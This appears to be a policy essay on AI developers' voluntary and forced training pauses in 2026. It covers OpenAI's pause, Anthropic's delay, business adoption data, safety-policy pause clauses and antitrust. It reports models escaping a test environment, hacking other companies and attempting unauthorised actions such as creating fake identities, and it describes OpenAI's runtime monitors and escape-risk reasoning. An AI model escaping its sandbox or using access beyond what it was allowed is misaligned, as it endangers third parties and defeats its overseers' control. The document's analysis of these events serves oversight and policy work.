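In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's pause followed this break-in and a finding in early August that an unreleased model, Astra, might have a critical level of hacking ability. The company told reporters that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But given the timing, the measures probably would not have come so soon without the break-in.

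OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes several halts of different lengths. Immediately after the break-in, the company stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more restricted way of running code, then checked each project separately before letting it resume.

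OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. When OpenAI published its account, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many projects involving Astra were still on hold.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety. Forlini adds that smaller training runs and work on customers' products continued. The pause therefore resembled Okta's partial halt more than Microsoft's stand-down, and customers had little reason to notice it.

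OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes engineers' time, idle equipment and any losses from a delayed release.

The monitoring that OpenAI introduced may cost more than the pause did. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the run, so short halts are now an ordinary part of training.

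OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it checks. (Inference means running a model, which reinforcement learning also requires because the model has to attempt the tasks.) Every $1 billion of monitored computing would therefore need another $200 million for monitoring, which is twice the official cost of Microsoft's stand-down. A developer that can't get more chips has to run the monitoring on the chips it already has, so ten weeks of monitored work would take twelve. In the worst case, OpenAI would lose the equivalent of another two-week pause for every ten weeks of monitored work, with no end date. However, only the monitored work slows down, and OpenAI says the overhead varies a lot between tasks.

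OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, just over two weeks after it published its account of the pause. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company offered the model only to businesses at first and said it surpassed Anthropic's best. Epoch AI's index supported this claim, so OpenAI was in the lead within weeks despite having paused, and Astra stayed at the top of the index until Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November.

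GPT-6 Astra must have been nearly finished in August, because OpenAI released it so soon afterward. A delay to the largest planned run would therefore affect later models. OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the stricter standards caused the cancellation, OpenAI lost a whole release to the August measures, not just two weeks. But OpenAI may have skipped the version because a better one was almost ready. At most 11 weeks passed between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is a short gap even for this industry.

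The pause may have helped OpenAI keep its staff. Several senior people who worked on safety or ethics had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. This is one outsider's opinion, but AI researchers can easily find other jobs, and losing them may set a developer back more than pausing training for two weeks would.

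OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was slowing work on Astra. Anthropic didn't follow, and maintained a week later that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In some of the race models, one firm's visible caution leads others to slow down too. That didn't happen here, perhaps because the two-week pause ended before anyone could respond.

### What businesses did in those months

Ramp's index shows whether customers left around the time of each halt. The table covers the months since Ramp changed its method. The September figures are approximate because they are calculated from the changes that Kharazian reported for October.

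| 2026 | What was happening | Anthropic | Change in points | OpenAI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Anthropic restricts Mythos | 41.0% | +2.5 | 39.5% | −0.1 |
| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline on the 12th | 42.4% | +1.4 | 39.5% | −0.1 |
| July | Fable 5 returns on the 1st | 43.5% | +1.1 | 39.7% | +0.2 |
| August | OpenAI announces its training pause | 43.8% | +0.3 | 39.8% | +0.1 |
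| September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | 43.7% | −0.1 | 40.6% | +0.8 |
| October | Neither developer announces a halt | 44.8% | +1.1 | 40.6% | 0 |

Anthropic's growth was 1.1 points lower in June than in May. If the withdrawal caused the whole difference, it reduced Anthropic's customers by about 2.6%. But a long boom coming to an end explains the slowdown better, because OpenAI gained none of those customers and Anthropic's growth kept slowing in July and August, when Fable was back on sale.

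The June figure also includes companies that cancelled after paying that month, so one that paid on 3 June and cancelled on 13 June still counts as a customer. July is a better test, and Anthropic gained 1.1 points that month.

The withdrawal also did little visible harm to Anthropic's revenue. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz doesn't list the withdrawal among the causes, which include Fable's data policy and the unpopularity of several Opus models. One of those models was Opus 4.8, the best one still available to most customers in June. People who tried it because they couldn't get Fable may have liked Anthropic less afterwards, and none of these figures would isolate that indirect harm.

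OpenAI's share barely moved in August, and a large loss of customers would have been visible. At the start of the year, about 4% of each developer's customers were cancelling every month. If the pause had raised OpenAI's cancellation rate to 5%, its share would have fallen by about 0.4 points, more than it moved in any month from May to August. Customers leaving OpenAI would most obviously have gone to Anthropic, but August was one of Anthropic's weakest months.

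A business that moved most of its work to Claude while keeping a small OpenAI subscription wouldn't affect these shares. Spending is a better guide to such customers, and Kharazian reports that in October, two months after the pause, businesses' spending on tokens grew by 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic. But Ramp's figures don't cover consumers, who provide a large part of OpenAI's revenue.

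OpenAI's share rose most in September, when it released Astra, gaining about 0.8 points after months of almost no change. Customers apparently respond more to a new model than to news that a developer has paused training. If so, a pause would hurt a developer mainly by delaying its next release, and OpenAI's pause in August ended too soon to delay Astra by much.

### What else changed that summer

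OpenAI's rivals had similar safety problems, so a customer who left over the July break-in had no obviously safer supplier to choose. Anthropic and Meta also reported incidents in which their models gained access to outside systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorised actions by models in its own hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Customers would find it easier to leave a developer that stopped because of a fault only its own models had.

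In August, median monthly spending per employee fell by 9.7%, from $7,976 to $7,205, among the 1% of businesses that spend the most on AI, according to Ramp. That month is especially hard to interpret because of the price cuts, the shift to cheaper models and the many engineers on holiday. Ramp also warns that this group is small and its figures volatile. A modest loss of business at OpenAI could easily have gone unnoticed in a fall that affected the whole market.

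OpenAI's price cuts may also have kept customers who would otherwise have left. If OpenAI made the cuts partly to make up for a delayed model, the pause cost it money even though its market share held steady. But Anthropic, which had not paused, was cutting prices at the same time, so competition and cheaper computing are more likely reasons for OpenAI's cuts.

A developer that stops in 2027 may face more competition. The share of businesses paying SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI developer, rose from 4% in July to 6.3% in October, and Kharazian expects the company to become a third serious competitor alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceXAI also has a lot of computing power, so it could take on many of a rival's customers at once, which Anthropic could not do in the spring.

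### Investors and Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share sale days before the government's order in June. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and Kahn thought the order might make them doubt whether the company could stay at the frontier. Linthicum told Roytburg that the fight with the government was hurting Anthropic's valuation, though he expected the two sides to settle quickly.

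Anthropic's share sale went ahead in November and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, at just over $97, even though US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At that price the company was worth $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*).

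This is 35% more than in June, but the offer price is a better measure of what Anthropic could raise. At that price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, 15% more than in June. Part of that increase is the $81.3 billion in cash that new shareholders had just paid in. Without it, the increase is about 7%, over a period when quarterly revenue rose by 45%. Investors were therefore paying less for each dollar of revenue than before the withdrawal.

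The withdrawal probably isn't the main reason. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, notes that people had once expected Anthropic to be worth $2 trillion, and mentions several causes for the weaker mood. Investors were worried about the debt and spending behind new data centres, Nvidia's chief executive had resigned the week before, politicians who opposed data centres had just won seats in Congress, and Anthropic's growth had slowed.

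Investors bought the shares knowing the risk of another withdrawal. In its prospectus, the company described the June order, warned that the government could do something similar again, and said its reputation could suffer with groups including customers, partners, employees and investors, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But investors may be less forgiving of an interruption that managers choose than of one the government imposes.

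Anthropic's ordinary shareholders will have little power to prevent a voluntary pause. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders control has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the board. Ordinary shareholders can't vote the managers out over a pause, but they can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for its computing contracts.

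OpenAI's pause in August provides less evidence. The company has no public share price, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the pause changed what investors would pay for it. Axios reported at the time that OpenAI was preparing for its own share sale. A company preparing to sell shares has a strong reason to avoid looking slow. OpenAI paused anyway, though only briefly and when Astra was nearly ready.

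### How the halts compare with the stand-down

| | Length | What stopped | What continued | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2002 | 59 days | New features for Windows | Sales of existing Windows | Server version about ten months late |
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | About two months | General release of Mythos | Training, and sales of other models | Fable 5 in June |
| Anthropic, June 2026 (forced) | 19 days | All use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Training, and sales of older models | Fable 5 back on 1 July |
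| OpenAI, August 2026 | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Reinforcement learning on models for release | Smaller runs, product work and all sales | GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |

Microsoft stopped feature work by everyone who contributed to Windows. Neither AI developer did anything so broad. Anthropic's researchers could keep improving Mythos while the company withheld it, so the restriction didn't delay their next model. OpenAI's pause interrupted only one stage of development, and only for some models.

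The voluntary halts also came at convenient times. Anthropic restricted Mythos when it had more customers than it could serve, and OpenAI paused when it had a leading model almost ready to sell. Microsoft's 2002 stand-down was similarly well timed, since Windows XP had been on sale for only a few months. A developer whose customers were leaving for a better model would risk much more by pausing, and none has yet done so.

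OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning was about a quarter as long as Microsoft's two-month stand-down, but it was longer relative to the time between releases, because AI developers release new versions far more often than Microsoft did. Two weeks is equal to almost a fifth of the time between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while two months is equal to about 6% of the time between Windows 95 and Windows 98. A two-month halt would take up most of the time between two OpenAI models.

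Microsoft planned to stop for 30 days but took almost twice as long because the work wasn't finished. OpenAI restarted some of its training after two weeks but kept its largest run on hold until it had more evidence that its models would behave as intended. Freedman told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on "market pressures" and on how hard developers find it to check their models' behaviour.

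## What developers say they would do, and on what conditions

OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026, and Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Neither waited for a promise from its rivals, although the leading AI developers said repeatedly that year that no company could safely slow down by itself. These actions are better evidence of what developers would do than their statements and written policies, but the statements and policies help explain when they might stop for longer.

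### The staff letter

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Its signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that society "may need the option to buy time". They wanted an international effort, with US support, to develop the tools for slowing down, and they described competitive pressure on countries as well as companies.

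The AI workers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said that "they don't want a pause", according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

On its first day, the letter had 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, according to a count reprinted by thezvi. That was 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about the letter on 2 August. SpaceX was conspicuously absent.

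Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. OpenAI was vaguer about timing, writing that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if progress became fast enough. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios, so the letter is better evidence of the companies' positions than of what employees would have written on their own.

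The signatories also disagreed about whether companies are unable or unwilling to stop alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor "is willing to stop unilaterally". A colleague who posts as viemccoy wrote that the letter asked the government for something "not possible for the labs to do on their own". If Gao is right, companies could still choose to stop alone.

### What Anthropic has asked governments to do

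Anthropic had made a similar request on 4 June. Axios reported that it was the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism. The company disclosed that its model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic asked for a conditional pause, in which all developers would stop together, and didn't offer to stop first.

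Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in a September essay and published a second part on 30 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The second part was more specific, describing two ways to slow development (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A government could limit the computing power companies use for AI research, or block them from training and deploying new models until they had matching safeguards. Amodei was open to both but preferred the second because it gives companies a reason to make their technology safer. He suggested that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause was warranted.

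A company with good safeguards would stop for less time under this rule than one with poor safeguards. Anthropic believes its safeguards are good, so the rule Amodei prefers would probably suit his company. That doesn't make the rule bad, but it is a reason not to treat the proposal as a sacrifice.

### What the speakers gain

Most employees gave up little by signing the letter, since it required no immediate change and their employers supported it. Critics suspect that the companies want to shape rules to hold back competitors (regulatory capture) or to advertise how powerful their products are. Robert O'Callahan, who signed, rejects both charges. He writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signatory he knows is sincere. He may well be right, but people can sincerely hold a belief that also suits their employer.

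Some statements were riskier for the people who made them. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September because he didn't want to contribute to its race with OpenAI, and wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making a model pursue what its developers intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

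Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. These employees had no obvious commercial reason to say so, but worried staff are more likely to talk to a reporter.

Lobbying is harder to reconcile with the public appeals. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A joint slowdown would need some kind of audit, because each company would want proof that the others had slowed down. A company that felt trapped by competition should welcome rules that bind its rivals, while one using it as an excuse would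 support rules in general and fight particular ones. OpenAI looks worse than Anthropic by this test, although it may have objected to the details of the state proposals.

### Pause clauses in the written policies

Since 2023, AI developers have published policies on how they will handle severe risks. A typical policy names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. The developer tests its models for this ability and promises certain safeguards once a model has it. If a model gains the ability before the safeguards are ready, the developer is supposed to stop.

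METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 of these policies. (METR is a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.) Nine companies had set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. SpaceX's AI developer, then called xAI, had set conditions only for releases.

The clearest unilateral promise was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which until February 2026 committed the company to pause training if a model's abilities advanced before the required security was in place. But a note in the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without them, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the danger.

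In the February 2026 revision, Anthropic dropped its general promise to stop alone and separated the steps it would take by itself from those it recommended for the whole industry. It still promised to delay development if the risk of catastrophe was serious and Anthropic had a significant lead over its rivals. This policy is very close to the argument about Microsoft, since it assumes that a developer can stop when it is well ahead but not in a close race. Epoch AI's scores suggest that no developer has had a dependable lead in 2026, so the condition may rarely apply.

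Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, writes that under the current policy, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's plans are safe enough. If their case for continuing relies heavily on the risk that other companies' systems already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both explicitly approve it.

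Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. Nolan describes the requirement for "Critical" models as a pledge to pause development until OpenAI can build better controls. But in the 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than that developer. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so this clause may change.

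Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some precautions do society little good unless every developer takes them, and that it might adopt them only if others did too.

| Policy | What would make the developer stop | How rivals affect the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | A model's abilities outrun its safeguards | Unilateral, but Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had already passed the threshold without them |
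| Anthropic, from February 2026 | A serious risk of catastrophe | Conditional on a significant lead |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A model reaches "Critical" before the controls are good enough | Unilateral, but OpenAI could adjust its safeguards after a rival's unsafe release |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A model reaches a critical level before the safeguards are ready | Conditional in part, since adoption may depend on what others do |

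These clauses make good sense for misuse. If a rival already sells a model that helps people make weapons, an attacker will use that one, so withholding a similar model protects almost nobody.

The reasoning is much weaker when the danger is a model escaping its developer's control, because each model adds a separate chance of disaster. If one model has a 5% chance of escaping, a second with the same independent chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to about 9.8%, and a rival's recklessness does not justify a developer in accepting that increase.

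If the clauses let every developer relax its safeguards after a rival does, the least careful company can set off a series of reductions. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would slow that decline but might not stop it.

### What Anthropic told its investors

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the delay in its October prospectus. The company had put off pretraining a new frontier model, the first and largest stage of training, because it wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) notes that Anthropic didn't name the model, date the delay or say whether it had changed the release schedule.

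Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and reduce its revenue growth. This is weak evidence of how much a pause would hurt the company. Investors can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk, but they seldom sue one for overstating risks, so lawyers include almost everything. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages concern risks, among them "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warned that its views on safety could provoke such a backlash. Speaking out therefore carries some political risk, even if it helps the company's reputation with customers.

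Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier AI development on its own. He also understood Anthropic to be claiming that it would lose to its rivals unless AI took over the work of improving AI. If the company believes this, pausing that work would threaten its whole plan. But Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down how much it would give up for safety, which a company about to sell shares has a strong incentive to do.

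### Anthropic delays its next model

Five weeks later, Anthropic took a step that looked very much like pacing by itself. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic might wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

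Some reports confused Anthropic's training delay with a delayed release. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes it correctly. According to Johnson, Anthropic had also postponed some launches until it could better detect misuse, and limited its own employees' use of one model. The training delay may be the one the company described in its prospectus. The length and purpose are similar, but Anthropic filed the prospectus before November.

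Anthropic's six-week delay is the best evidence so far that a developer with close rivals can stop voluntarily. OpenAI paused after its models had hacked another company, and Zoom and Okta froze features after public failures. Anthropic acted before a failure, which should be harder to justify to customers and investors. The delay is about 70% as long as Microsoft's stand-down. At Epoch's long-run rate of progress, it would set Anthropic back 1.6 points, less than most recent gaps between the leading developers. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

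However, Anthropic chose a comfortable time. It had released the record-setting Fable 5.2 and completed its share sale that month. It also kept selling its models, and researchers could work on other stages of development. An extension beyond January would be a harder test, particularly if OpenAI had pulled ahead by then.

Amodei described his aim as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and using market-like forces to spread them. Johnson took the essay to mean that Anthropic wouldn't stand aside while competitors passed it. The delay is unilateral, but Anthropic's willingness to repeat or extend it may depend on what its rivals do.

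### Who could overrule a pause

Anthropic's managers have little protection from customers, unlike Microsoft's in 2002, but they have considerable protection from shareholders. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that buyers of its ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares.

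The founders' majority comes from a single special share. If most of them can't agree on how to use it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. Public shareholders could therefore decide some questions if the founders couldn't agree on a pause, but they couldn't decide the election of the directors whom the trust chooses.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit (Anthropic). If shareholders sued over an expensive pause, the directors who approved it could also cite that duty in their defense.

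None of this obliges Anthropic to pause. The same structure would protect the founders if they decided to continue against the advice of their safety staff. Sharma notes that outside shareholders who wanted to enforce the trust's terms would need to hold, alone or as a group, at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's first-day value, that stake would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. Sharma suggests that before approving any launch, boards instead ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay. A company would then know which bills would continue during a delay and whether it could afford to use its own safeguards.

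### Two readings of the opposite decisions in August

In August, OpenAI paused some of its training, while Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios. The two companies faced much the same competition.

OpenAI paused while its main rival carried on, which it could not have done if competition left these companies no choice. The two companies differed in August mostly in what they had found in their own models and how good they thought their safeguards were. This supports the view that competition is partly an excuse, and that managers can stop when they consider the danger serious enough. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought OpenAI's pause could guide others. She described pacing as companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to.

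But OpenAI stopped most of the affected work for only two weeks, after an embarrassing break-in, and might have lost more by continuing. If so, the pause doesn't show that OpenAI could bear a real loss. Anthropic, meanwhile, was preparing to sell shares, which made it a bad time to announce an avoidable delay. By September, Altman considered listing OpenAI "ill-advised", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026). The two companies may therefore have differed more in their finances than in the competition they faced for customers.

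Competition probably limits when these companies will stop and for how long, but doesn't prevent them from stopping. Both have accepted delays of weeks on their own, but neither has offered to stop for many months unless others do too. This is roughly what one would expect when rivals are a few months apart, because a delay of weeks reduces a developer's lead or puts it slightly behind, while a delay of a year could leave it far behind.

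### Agreements between rivals

Microsoft's near-monopoly protected it because its customers had no better alternative. An agreement among all the leading AI developers could protect them in a similar way while it lasted. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California asked the developers to establish such an agreement immediately, negotiating it jointly and letting third parties verify it. The legislators still favoured government action but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

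Antitrust law makes a coordinated slowdown risky, and Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the staff letter, mentioned it as one of the difficulties. US law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and a joint decision to delay better products could easily look like such an agreement. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest US carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled by promising not to do so.

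A good motive may not be enough of a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem, since Congress had already decided in favour of it. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous might have their argument rejected for the same reason.

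Narrower agreements carry less legal risk. Developers could share reports of dangerous incidents or agree on common tests, while each company decided for itself how to respond to a bad result. They can also lobby together for a law, because US courts generally protect joint appeals to the government even when the proposed law would reduce competition. The staff letter was an appeal of this kind. The companies therefore have a legal reason to involve the government, but antitrust law doesn't prevent any of them from pausing alone.

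### Rules for everyone, and how to check them

A law that bound every developer would remove most of the antitrust problem, and no company would have to rely on its rivals' promises. In Gan's model, a common speed limit reduces the risk of catastrophe much more than a pause by one of three developers. Someone would still have to check that the companies complied.

A large pretraining run is relatively easy to detect because it occupies many chips and uses a lot of electricity for weeks. Smaller experiments and the use of an unreleased model for research are easier to hide among ordinary work. If a rule covered only pretraining, developers could move their chips and researchers to reinforcement learning and keep improving their models.

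Amodei's preferred rule would be harder to apply, because a regulator would have to judge whether a company's safeguards were good enough. The developers themselves disagreed in August about what their findings required. The regulator would also depend on the developers for much of the evidence, and each developer would benefit from a favourable decision.

Anthropic has placed evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models, Johnson reports. It will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to help train later ones. Outsiders would have no way to tell whether it had waited unless the embedded evaluators confirmed it, and Anthropic's rivals might not trust evaluators whom Anthropic had chosen. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, which suggests that such access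 would be more useful if the evaluators could report to competitors or a regulator.

Developers also have reason to be wary of the government. Nolan reports that when employees published their letter, the Trump administration had been restricting advanced models with few rules and little transparency. Companies could plan for a pause under a predictable law, but they would all be less reliable suppliers if an official could order one at any time.

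### Developers in other countries

In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the usual objection to pausing: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". According to Axios, he said nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. A US law could stop American companies from overtaking one another, but a Chinese developer could still catch up with them all.

This objection is stronger for longer pauses. Amodei wrote that US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept their usual pace, a six-week delay by all US developers would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a year's delay would use up all of it.

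The effect of a pause also depends on what companies stop doing. Some developers train their models on the answers of more advanced ones, a practice called distillation, and Amodei has called for a crackdown on doing this at industrial scale. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, US companies that withhold new models would slow Chinese progress as well as their own. US companies that pause training but keep selling their best existing models would give competitors abroad more time to learn from those models.

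Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks an agreement could begin with only the United States and China. Nolan reports that some experts compare such an agreement to nuclear arms control, in which each side limits itself because it can check the other. When Bessent says China won't pause, he is predicting its response to a unilateral American pause. China might respond differently to an offer that required each country to pause and let the other inspect it.
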